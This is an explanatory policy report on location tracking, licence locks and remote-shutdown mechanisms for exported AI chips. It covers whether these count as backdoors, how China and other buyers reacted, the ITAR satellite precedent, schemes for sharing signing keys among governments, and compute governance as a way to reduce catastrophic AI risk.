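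A hidden command is a backdoor under any of these definitions, whether a spy agency, a chipmaker or an intruder wrote it. A location check is not a backdoor if the owner knows about it and it does only what its documentation describes. This is true even if the check is compulsory, though the owner may resent the inspection. The check would become a backdoor if its software also read the customer's work, or if an undisclosed party could use it to change the chip.

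A signed update creates a backdoor when it quietly adds a power that the owner hasn't accepted. This could happen to a chip that had no backdoor when it was sold, so public release notes and outside review of each update would be better evidence than Nvidia's assurance.

The documented licence is the hardest case to classify. If the buyer accepted it at purchase, with clear rules about when the issuer may refuse to renew, it is better described as a lock to which someone else holds the key. If a government or maker imposes it on chips already sold, or can refuse renewal for any reason, "backdoor" seems fair in the looser sense that people use for Clipper, where the owner knows about the mechanism but can't control it. Disclosure lets a buyer walk away before the sale, but it doesn't prevent a theft or an expired certificate, so even a fully disclosed licence scheme could stop a hospital's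 computers.

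## How have China and other buyers responded?

Buyers who object to chips that outsiders can track or lock can refuse them if another seller offers a good enough alternative. China has gone furthest in refusing, and it began before any American law required tracking. Buyers in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Europe have mostly asked Washington for more chips, and many have accepted stricter checks to get them.

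### The H20 summons

Washington blocked Nvidia in April 2025 from selling China the H20, a slower chip designed to fit under the export limits, then gave permission again in July. Chinese demand was strong enough that Nvidia ordered 300,000 more, according to a Reuters report carried by Deutsche Welle. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet and data regulator, summoned the company to explain the "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20.

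The regulator gave two reasons, neither of which was a finding about the H20 itself. American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "already mature", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The technologies could be mature without being in the H20. heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025) gives a similar translation and adds that the regulator asked Nvidia for documents. The English news report that Schneier quoted gave a stronger version of the claim, in which the experts had revealed that the chips had these functions.

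The regulator did not name the experts or publish any test results. It may have had in mind the RAND and CNAS licensing papers of 2024, but those papers proposed a lock and didn't claim to have found one. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, was sceptical because the announcement had so little detail, according to remarks a reader reproduced on Schneier's blog.

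The American debate clearly prompted the summons, though. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) links it to Foster's tracking plan and to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released the week before. The proposal to track chips was enough to give Beijing grounds to question the H20, which had no tracking requirement.

### From discouragement to a halt

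Over the following weeks Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In August the Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders had also been insulted by a television remark from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get addicted to American technology. In September the newspaper reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China.

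In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip. Sales to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The chips also had to pass through the United States, where they incurred a 25 percent tariff. The Chinese government was already worried about tampering and probably did not welcome having the chips routed through the United States.

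This time Beijing was the main obstacle. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But by early November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several big internet companies had each received about 10,000 of the chips.

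Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of that generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it was no longer shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not explain why. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told TechCrunch that China had largely refused deliveries even before then, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

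### Fear of backdoors, or protection for Huawei?

China's notices of August 2025 fit a fear of hidden functions, which would lead a government to keep Nvidia's chips out of ministries and military laboratories. Its import policy of 2026 fits rather better with a wish to build up its own chip industry, which would lead it to keep Nvidia's chips out wherever Chinese chips could do the job. CNA cites a July report by The Information, a technology publication, that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference. Inference is the work of running finished models, which Chinese chips handle more easily than training.

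Even that evidence is ambiguous. A remote shutdown would do more damage to a service that millions of people use every day than to a training run, which a company could restart elsewhere. So a government worried about an off-switch might also reserve Nvidia's chips for training.

Reuters' sources describe the motive as reluctance to depend on American technology, a concern that could exist even if the chips had no backdoor. Washington had stopped and restarted H20 sales using only its ordinary power over exports, so any Chinese official planning a data centre could see that supplies were unreliable.

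Chinese companies don't behave as if they fear the hardware. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the company cannot legally sell there, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that the export rules allow. These companies may care less than their government about national security, but they know the machines well and are paying a premium for them.

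The backdoor accusation probably strengthened a policy that Beijing had other reasons to follow. Nvidia's location service cannot yet identify an individual H200, so Nvidia could not have used it to track the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. When the Chip Security Act and two other bills moved towards inclusion in the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced all three as a threat to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Dropping the tracking requirement alone would therefore probably not reopen the Chinese market.

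### How good are the Chinese chips?

Suppliers shipped about 2 million data-centre accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to data from the market research firm IDC seen by Reuters and reported in *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026). Nvidia supplied 678,000, or 34 percent, down 44 percent from a year before. Huawei supplied 572,000, or 28 percent. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 percent, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. Chinese makers together had about 64 percent, up from 41 percent for the whole of 2025, according to World Journal's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%*, and the bank UBS expects their share to reach 88 percent in 2028.

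According to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the company's Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, a stronger claim than IDC's, but he has published no sales figures. He also concedes that each Ascend chip is weaker than Nvidia's.

IDC measures market share by the number of chips, so a weak chip adds as much to a maker's share as a strong one. *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026) gives published specifications that show how much the chips differ in performance. The first column of figures gives the speed of 8-bit arithmetic, and the second gives how fast the chip can read data from its memory.

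| Chip | Available | Quadrillion operations a second | Memory speed, terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | Now | 4.5 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 9.6 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 17.5 | about 22 |
| Huawei Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 38.4 |

Huawei's Ascend 960DT will do arithmetic about as fast as the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. The Ascend 980, due in 2029, would have about 41 percent of the speed of Nvidia's 2026 chip. Huawei is much more competitive on memory speed, which matters a great deal for inference because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. The same split appears at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which has made its models run considerably faster on Ascend chips but still relies on Nvidia for training large ones.

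Chinese buyers can switch to Huawei's chips for much of their inference, but less easily for training. Buyers in other countries mostly cannot switch to Huawei. Xu says Huawei has no plans for large exports because it can't meet demand at home, though a few countries with urgent needs may get limited quantities. Production is the main constraint, since China's chip factories lack the most advanced chip-printing machines, which ASML is not allowed to sell them.

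Jensen Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow, and The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against tighter controls. The argument was more convincing when Washington was blocking the sales. In 2026 the United States approved H200 sales to China but Beijing kept the chip out, so Huawei would have had much of that protection even without American controls. Those controls may still have led Beijing to start protecting Huawei, because Beijing learned from them that it needed a domestic supplier.

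### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have accepted security conditions in order to buy chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, began removing Chinese equipment in 2023 to keep its American suppliers, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it the following year. In May 2025 the Emirati and American governments announced a planned five-gigawatt AI data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates also promised to align its security rules with American ones and to prevent chips from being diverted.

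In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to strict security and reporting requirements. Neither the Emirati nor the Saudi government has publicly cited tracking as a reason to buy chips elsewhere. Their main difficulty was getting licences, which arrived about six months after the deals were announced.

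This is fairly good evidence that wealthy buyers will accept monitoring in exchange for supply. It is weaker evidence that they would accept an off-switch, since nobody asked them to. Both countries were also negotiating directly with the White House, which a small Malaysian cloud company cannot do.

### Southeast Asia

Malaysia has the most to lose, with 385.7 billion ringgit of data-centre investment since 2021, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. In response to American pressure, its government has since July 2025 required a permit and 30 days' notice for any export or transshipment of American AI chips.

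Malaysia also showed how hard it is to turn to Huawei. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would run a national AI system on Ascend chips and install 3,000 of them by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks within about a day. The previous week, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips could breach American export controls, even outside the United States.

The November 2026 licence rule caused much more visible alarm than tracking did. The day after Washington announced it, shares in two Malaysian data-centre suppliers, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, fell by nearly 20 percent, and shares in YTL Power, an Nvidia partner, fell by almost 10 percent. Singapore opened talks with American officials about how legitimate companies could keep their access to chips, and said it would not tolerate companies that evaded the rules.

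Nvidia's own tracking requirement followed two weeks later. Nvidia is also asking cloud customers to guarantee that no restricted company will use their chips remotely, according to World Journal. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia plans physical inspections after delivery but has not described any penalties for customers who fail to comply. So far there is little sign that Southeast Asian operators are cancelling orders over the software, but it is too early to learn much from that, and these companies depend on Nvidia and tend to keep any objections private.

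### Europe

European governments worry more openly about dependence on the United States, but they too have mainly asked for more chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales to some EU countries, including Poland. The European Commission protested that the EU should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May.

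In a joint trade statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern". Europe's own alternatives are tiny by comparison. In March 2025 the Dutch company Axelera AI won up to €61.6 million in public money to develop an inference chip, a few percent of the price of one large AI data centre.

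Distrust of American technology has had more effect where buyers have a substitute. After its chief prosecutor reportedly lost his Microsoft email account, the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. A court can make that change in months, but a European laboratory would find it much harder to give up Nvidia's chips and the software built around them.

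Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) traces the unease to Washington's changes of policy. Trump dropped the Biden rule and relaxed controls on the H200 while Congress was trying to tighten them. The paper concludes that allies should be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control and should spread their infrastructure among like-minded countries. That concern covers cloud services and models as well as chips, and it would remain if Congress dropped the tracking requirement, though an off-switch would make it much more concrete.

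### What happened to American satellites

Opponents of chip controls often cite satellites as proof that strict rules drive customers away. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and American companies helped investigate the failure. Congress concluded that the help might have improved Chinese missiles, and in 1998 it moved commercial satellites onto the list of military goods covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). From March 1999, American satellites and foreign satellites with American parts needed the same kind of export permission as weapons.

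The French-Italian manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded with "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly had no controlled American components. China could launch them without US approval, and did so several times from 2005 onwards.

Ryan Zelnio calculated in The Space Review in 2006 that American satellite makers' share of the commercial market had dropped from an average of 83 percent before 1999 to 50 percent. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, estimated in 2012 that the United States had lost $21 billion in satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009. The decline followed the rule, but these figures don't show how much of it the rule caused.

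The telecoms crash of the early 2000s cut orders, the euro was initially weak, and European manufacturers had improved. In a government survey published in 2007, American space companies attributed about $600 million a year in lost foreign sales to the rules. That is less than a third of the trade group's yearly average, even though the companies had an incentive to blame regulation. By around 2010, Space Systems/Loral, in California, was again among the leading builders of large commercial satellites, with the rules still in force.

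Sales of ITAR-free satellites can explain only a small part of the loss. If customers worldwide ordered 20 large satellites a year, a fall in the American share from 83 to 50 percent would mean American makers lose 6 or 7 orders a year, or about 66 over a decade. Thales sold fewer than ten ITAR-free satellites. American makers may have lost more orders because of delay, since an ordinary European or Asian customer could avoid months of American paperwork by buying any European satellite, ITAR-free or not.

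The ITAR-free label also proved unreliable. In 2013 the American component maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over unlicensed exports, including parts that ended up in Chinese-launched satellites, and Thales Alenia dropped the line. A chip designer who promised a product free of American technology would face the same problem with its design software and factory equipment. A law signed in January 2013 let the president relax the satellite rules, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's control in 2014, more than 15 years after the original change. The Chip Security Act's competitiveness waiver could in principle allow a faster correction.

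The satellite case suggests that controls reduce sales when customers can buy a comparable product elsewhere, as they could by 1999. AI chip buyers mostly can't do that yet, and supply is short. The bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion next year, but Kress said that the backlog of other orders would make up for it. Buyers will have more choice if the shortage ends while locked or tracked chips are still competing with unlocked ones.

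### Could tracking open markets?

Three companies that develop tracking technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, made the opposite argument to Congress in June 2026. They wrote that better verification would raise sales, speed up export approvals and open new markets, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They also acknowledged that they would profit. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members would make any extra sales, feared that the Act would reduce their exports.

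The tracking firms' argument is reasonable but limited. When officials refuse a licence because they fear the chips will disappear, daily proof of location partly addresses that fear. The Gulf approvals show that Commerce will sometimes release chips in return for security commitments, and the EU statement included a similar bargain, in which Washington said it would try to make exports easier once the European requirements were in place. Neither shows that location checks in particular were the deciding factor.

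The November rule is less encouraging. It exempts shipments to companies with American headquarters or an American parent that file certain reports, but a Malaysian company gets no such exemption for running Nvidia's tracking software. Commerce evidently cares who owns a data centre and who rents its chips, and a ping can't show either. The June draft of the Act only lets Commerce recommend looser rules for chips that carry the mechanisms.

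A data centre in Johor could reasonably accept location checks if they came with faster licences. If it has to install the software and still wait months for permission, it takes on the burden of verification without the market access that supporters of verification promise.

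## Can the power be divided or limited?

A buyer who has to accept a key holder can still ask for limits on what the key holder may do. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed quite a few, of which the strongest remove a power altogether, weaker ones divide it among several governments, and the weakest leave it undivided but add rules about its use. Nearly all of them have a drawback, because a limit that stops a government from harming an honest owner usually also makes smuggling somewhat easier.

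### Chips that can only report

Nobody can remotely switch off a chip that only reports its location, because it has no licence check and accepts no stop command. This design prevents a government from shutting chips down suddenly or stopping them by quietly delaying licence renewals. However, a smuggled chip in Shenzhen also keeps running after the location check reveals it.

A buyer can test part of the claim. The company in Johor could disconnect one server from the network for three months and monitor its speed. If the speed doesn't change, the server's chips have no licence that expires within three months. The test can't detect a hidden command triggered by a secret message or show what the next firmware update will do.

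Future updates are the main weakness of such limits, because some supporters have seen location reporting as a first step. The original version of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025) gave the Commerce Department a year to assess what to add to the "primary" mechanisms. IAPS's 2024 study *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggested that regulators might eventually lock or slow chips remotely if they are in restricted places.

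One safeguard is a ratchet, which lets a chip's rules only become looser over time. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that makers could get this effect by not forcing updates, since owners would install only the ones that helped them. But owners could then also refuse an update that fixes a flaw in the location check.

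Owners of chips that only report their location can still face legal trouble. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai warn that if Washington made tracking a condition of a licence exception, a European or Asian institute whose chips left their approved site could lose the exception. The institute might also fall under General Prohibition 10, an American rule against selling, servicing or using an item that someone has knowingly supplied in breach of export controls. The chips would still work, but a cautious repair company might refuse to service them.

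Owners would have more control if they started each check themselves. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could periodically ask exporters or users to ping the nearest landmark. *The Closing Window* instead argues for an always-on mechanism, because one that an owner can disable cannot show that a chip is where it should be. A compromise is to let owners refuse a check but treat the refusal as a reason to investigate.

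The June draft of the Act, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published, includes an optional reporting duty that would cover failed checks as well as confirmed diversions. CAIS Action Fund had described a narrower arrangement, in which companies notify the government only after confirming a diversion.

### Who runs the servers, and what they learn

Having a BIS-certified third party run the landmark and reporting servers, as CSET recommends, would limit the chip designer more than the government. It would stop Nvidia from overlooking a favoured customer's missing chips or using location data to help its sales team. It should not weaken enforcement, and might improve it. Buyers could check the operator by timing their own chips from their own server.

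But BIS could withdraw the landmark operator's certificate, and Commerce could subpoena its records. A narrow technical body can sometimes resist political pressure. In March 2022 ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates internet domain names, refused Ukraine's request to cut off Russia's domains. Ukraine had no power to give ICANN orders, though, whereas Washington could give them to an American landmark operator.

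Landmark servers run by several states would be harder for one government to control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that geofenced chips could accept the landmarks of several states, so that no state could shut them down by manipulating its own. But one dishonest operator could then defeat the geofence. A government could label a server in Shenzhen as a Singapore landmark and let smuggled chips nearby pass the check. Requiring replies from two countries would make this harder, but would also reduce the number of countries needed to block the chip.

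Chips could also call landmarks anonymously, so that an operator couldn't single out one company. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that the operator might refuse to answer anonymous calls.

The power can also be limited by restricting how much a location check reveals. Hoefer warns that tracking could create a global digital footprint that exposes sensitive sites. A checker who only needs to know whether a chip is in China doesn't need its coordinates, and the answer can be as coarse as "not in a forbidden country".

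The chip in Johor could give such an answer by replying late on purpose. It normally replies to the Singapore landmark in 3 milliseconds, which places it within 300 km. A reply after 18 milliseconds would show only that it was within 1,800 km. That still rules out Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is more than 1,900 km away, but leaves most of Southeast Asia possible. But a smuggler would also delay replies on purpose, so the checker would need to set a limit in advance and ignore any delay below it.

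*Private Proofs of When and Where* (2026) explores a more exact method, the zero-knowledge position proof, which lets someone prove a statement about location without revealing anything else. One suggested use is proving that a GPU is inside an American data centre without disclosing which one. This is theoretical cryptography so far, and no AI chip offers it.

Coarse location answers would protect owners only if the rest of the system revealed no more than the answers do. A landmark usually receives the network address that a reply comes from, which can reveal the city or the company. If Commerce also kept the register that the June draft allows, it would already have the street address.

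### Three signatures out of five

If a chip must have a licence, its designers can at least divide the power to grant one. Suppose the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, France and Malaysia each hold a key, and a chip needs signatures from any three of them to renew its licence. If Washington refuses, any three of the other four can still keep the chips in Johor running. Three governments would have to refuse before any chip stopped.

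Requiring all five signatures would be far worse for the owner, even though it sounds safer, because any one government could then shut down every chip by not signing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that a similar scheme, in which chips would run a job only after every party had signed it, could give enormous power to each party with a veto.

If *k* of *n* holders must sign a renewal, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals stop the chip. If the system uses a stop command instead, *k* holders must sign it to stop the chip.

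| Signatures required, out of five | Governments that must refuse to stop a licensed chip | Governments that must sign to stop a chip by command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Under a stop command, requiring more signatures always protects the owner. Under a licence, it always exposes the owner to more vetoes.

The difference is large. Suppose each government has a 10 percent chance of refusing a renewal for political reasons, whatever the others do. With one key holder, the chance of a shutdown is 10 percent. If all five must sign, it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. With three of five, at least three must refuse, and the chance falls to 0.9 percent:

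10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

Governments influence one another, so that last figure is too optimistic. Suppose Washington has decided to refuse and needs at least two of the other four governments to join it. If each has a 20 percent chance of following, the shutdown succeeds 18 percent of the time. If that chance rises to 50 percent, the success rate rises to 69 percent. The choice of key holders therefore matters at least as much as the number of signatures required. A Malaysian buyer would not be much reassured if all five governments depended on American security guarantees.

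Requiring fewer signatures to license a chip protects owners better, but it also helps smugglers. Aarne and Petrie describe a licence that needs a signature from only one of several major states, so all of them would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. If China were among those states, it could license every smuggled chip in Shenzhen. That might suit a treaty that China had joined, but it would defeat an export control aimed at China. If a licence needed signatures from three of five states, smugglers would need three lax governments or three stolen keys.

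Diplomats have used this approach before. Under the UN Security Council's 2015 resolution lifting sanctions on Iran, if a party to the nuclear agreement complained, the sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The relief worked like a licence that any permanent member could refuse to renew. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month despite opposition from Russia and China.

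### How several governments can sign

The simplest method is to store five public keys in the chip and have it count valid signatures. The alternative is to split one secret key into shares. The earlier RSA example used a secret key of 7 to sign the message "4", which gave a signature of 16. Suppose France holds a share of 3 and Japan a share of 4, which add up to the key. France raises 4 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. Japan raises 4 to the 4th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 25. Multiplying 31 by 25 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 16, the same signature, although neither government used the whole key.

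More elaborate schemes let any three of five governments sign, and let the five create their key shares together so that the whole key never exists in one place. The combined signature looks like an ordinary one, so Petrie's security blocks, which have a single public key wired in, should be able to accept it without redesign. Two governments could also lose their shares without leaving every chip permanently unusable. But the buyer couldn't tell from a combined signature which governments had signed, as it could if each government had its own key.

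No AI chip on sale needs several governments' signatures, but since 2010 ICANN has used shared control for the master key that protects the internet's domain name system. At least three of seven trusted volunteers from around the world must attend to unlock the signing equipment. The system is well tested, though a jammed safe delayed one signing ceremony in 2020. Both signing sites are in the United States, so the equipment is still within one government's physical reach.

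*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, as a different precedent. This one is less comforting for a foreign buyer, because the United States introduced the locks in the 1960s largely to keep control of American weapons stationed with its NATO allies. That is closer to one government controlling equipment in another country.

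### The firmware signer can undo the sharing

Shared licences work only if the chip keeps counting signatures correctly, and its firmware controls the counting. Nvidia alone signs the firmware for its chips. If Washington compelled the company to issue an update that accepted only an American signature, every chip that installed it would require that one signature instead of three of five.

Wiring the keys into the silicon would protect existing chips, but a government could still order the designer to put different keys into the next generation.

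Aarne and Petrie would put the firmware under shared control as well. In their basic plan, a small group of major states or blocs, called approvers, would all have to sign any new firmware. Requiring unanimity protects owners from rule changes, as it does from stop commands, because neither can happen unless every approver acts. But each firmware version would expire after a few months, so a single approver could shut down all the chips by refusing to sign the next one. To prevent this, they would let a smaller number of approvers, perhaps only one, extend the current version.

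An approver could abuse this too, by publicly agreeing to stricter rules and then secretly extending the old version for its own data centres. Requiring a majority for extensions would make cheating harder, but if there were only three approvers, two could threaten to withhold an extension from the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest storing each approver's key in a tamper-proof processor that numbers everything it signs, which might stop the approver from signing two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

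The arrangement would slow security fixes, because every approver would have to agree to them. The approver least worried about a risk would decide whether the rules addressed it. Small countries would have little influence, since Aarne and Petrie suggest that a whole bloc of them might share one approver's seat. Malaysia would then have to negotiate with its neighbours over how to use their shared vote.

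### Designs that buyers can inspect

A promise of shared keys gives a buyer little protection if the buyer can't tell which keys are in the chip. Aarne and Petrie favour open designs, which anyone may read, partly because commercial chipmakers rush products to market and buyers are poorly placed to judge how secure those products are. They point to OpenTitan and Caliptra, open-source projects that design the small security components a chip uses to check its firmware. An open design makes it harder to include a hidden command, and it weakens enforcement little, because a good signature scheme stays secure even when smugglers know exactly how it works.

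Real products have adopted this limit more than they have shared keys. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia jointly launched Caliptra, an open chip component, in 2022, and the code of the Fleet Intelligence agent is public. But the rest of a chip can still be closed, and the firmware that runs Nvidia's GPUs remains largely closed.

Reading a design also doesn't prove that a factory followed it. Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors watch production and test a random sample, perhaps one device in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, testing would have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of catching at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance would be less than 10 percent. Random testing is therefore much more likely to expose a plan to disable a whole country's chips than a plan to disable one laboratory's.

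Rival blocs could instead each build their own guard processor and put both in every chip. The chip would lock if the two processors' outputs disagreed, so neither bloc could use a hidden feature in its own processor to steal data unnoticed. Aarne and Petrie illustrate the added expense with an increase from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost. But either bloc could stop the chip by making its own processor disagree, which is the same problem as requiring all five signatures.

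### Public logs and longer licences

A public log of stop commands would expose abuses without preventing them. A chip could ignore any command that wasn't in the log. Similarly, since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has generally rejected new website certificates that don't appear in public logs, which makes it hard to issue a false one secretly.

Abuse of licences is harder to log because it consists of not signing them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that an issued licence is proof of its own issue, while proving that no licence was issued is technically harder. A useful log would therefore record each licence request and when it arrived, so that everyone could see if one company kept waiting much longer than the rest.

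Such a log would also show competitors roughly how many chips each company runs. Coded names would hide this, but would make unfair treatment harder to spot unless the victim came forward. The June draft instead keeps its records confidential. Supporters of the Act can point to its unclassified yearly reports to Congress, which CAIS Action Fund contrasts with the Clipper chip's secret algorithms, but these are much less detailed than a record of every decision.

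Longer licences need no new institution. They delay the effect of a refusal, which gives the owner time to negotiate or find other chips. The table uses the earlier example of 100,000 chips with evenly spread renewals, and the Super Micro prices of about $31,000 for a chip and up to $62,000 for a smuggled one. It assumes a chip loses value evenly over five years.

| Licence term | Chips stopped after a three-month refusal | Most that a smuggled chip's remaining licence is worth |
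|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 100% | about $1,000 |
| 1 year | 25% | $12,400 |
| 2 years | 12.5% | $24,800 |

Under an ordinary embargo, the country would lose 5 percent of its chips over the same three months. On these figures, smuggling would lose money with any licence shorter than about two and a half years. The real limit is probably lower, because a chip is worth most when it is new. Even so, 30-day licences look much shorter than export enforcement needs.

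The allowance in Petrie's designs disappears when the chip loses power, so a one-year licence would last only until the next power cut. Designers could store the allowance in protected memory instead, but a smuggled chip would then arrive in Shenzhen with the rest of its licence intact.

A fallback mode that always allowed some basic computing would further limit the effect of an expired licence, though no product has one. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, but expect major states to reject it if it kept them from developing advanced AI. A buyer could test such a mode by letting one machine's licence lapse.

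### Sunset dates and courts

A sunset date ends a power unless lawmakers renew it, but governments can find another legal basis for it. The Export Administration Act, the main American export-control law before 2018, lapsed in 2001. Presidents kept its regulations in force for another 17 years by declaring an emergency under the 1977 emergency law. The June draft's timetable ends with the last assessments and gives no date for the location requirement to lapse.

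A sunset built into the chip would be more reliable, though nobody sells such a chip either. The chip could stop requiring licences after, say, four years of running time. Buyers could inspect that rule in an open design, and smugglers would gain unlicensed use only in the last part of the chip's life.

Court review would help owners whom a government singled out, if the court acted in time. In January 2021 the US Defense Department put the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi on a list of alleged military companies, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. Xiaomi sued, and a federal judge suspended the ban about eight weeks later. But Xiaomi relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, and the June draft exempts Commerce's decisions from that act. A 30-day licence would also have expired before the ruling.

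A company in Johor would have weaker constitutional claims than Nvidia, because the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. Court review would protect foreign owners properly only if Congress gave them a right to sue and required the licence signer to keep renewing their licences until a judge ruled. Smugglers might exploit the delay, but to do so they would have to tell a judge where their chips were.

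### Control by treaty

A treaty could combine several of these limits, with published rules, shared keys and a body to settle disputes. Ansari reviews several proposals, including one by the researcher Haydn Belfield for an international AI agency and a chip agreement modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. He finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering and built-in enforcement, are the least mature.

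*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an AI agreement into its rules, the institution that enforces them and the technical mechanisms. It analyses only whether the mechanisms are feasible, leaving aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems such as who appoints the signers and what happens when they disagree. A buyer would care most about those two questions.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) identifies adoption by chipmakers as the main obstacle, and argues that they would prefer one multilateral standard to separate versions for different governments. It suggests that development banks could subsidise the first governed chips in national health systems and schools. Hospitals would be a poor place to start, because a chip that needs a licence could stop working if the licence were withheld.

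States could also limit themselves without giving anyone else a key to their chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes binding commitments, in which owners lock their own chips to a rule for a fixed time and cannot unlock them early. Two rivals could make matching commitments and renew them before they expired, so each would have some warning if the other meant to leave. Neither could use the arrangement to shut down the other's chips.

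Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export checks could serve as a trial for the verification that future AI agreements would need. The closest working model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects and reports but cannot shut down anyone's reactor. Governments then debate how to respond to its findings.

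## Would such controls make an AI catastrophe less likely?

An inspectorate for AI chips, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, appeals most to people who fear a catastrophe in which AI systems kill very large numbers of people, permanently escape human control or help a small group take over a country. Many of them want to go beyond catching smugglers and limit who can build the most powerful systems, and some would accept locks on lawfully owned chips to do it. Others who share the fear think such locks could help cause a catastrophe.

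### Does it help to have fewer developers?

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Girish Sastry and colleagues start from the point that a government can physically control chips more easily than data, algorithms and finished models, which anyone can copy. Only a few companies make the chips, and training a leading model takes thousands of them, usually in one large building that uses a lot of power. A government can find such buildings, count the chips and keep them away from particular people.

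Training a very large model takes many chips. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold for training runs at 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do 990 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and Sastry and colleagues assume that it achieves 30 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 90 days on about 43,000 H100s, and more than a century for a group with 100 smuggled ones.

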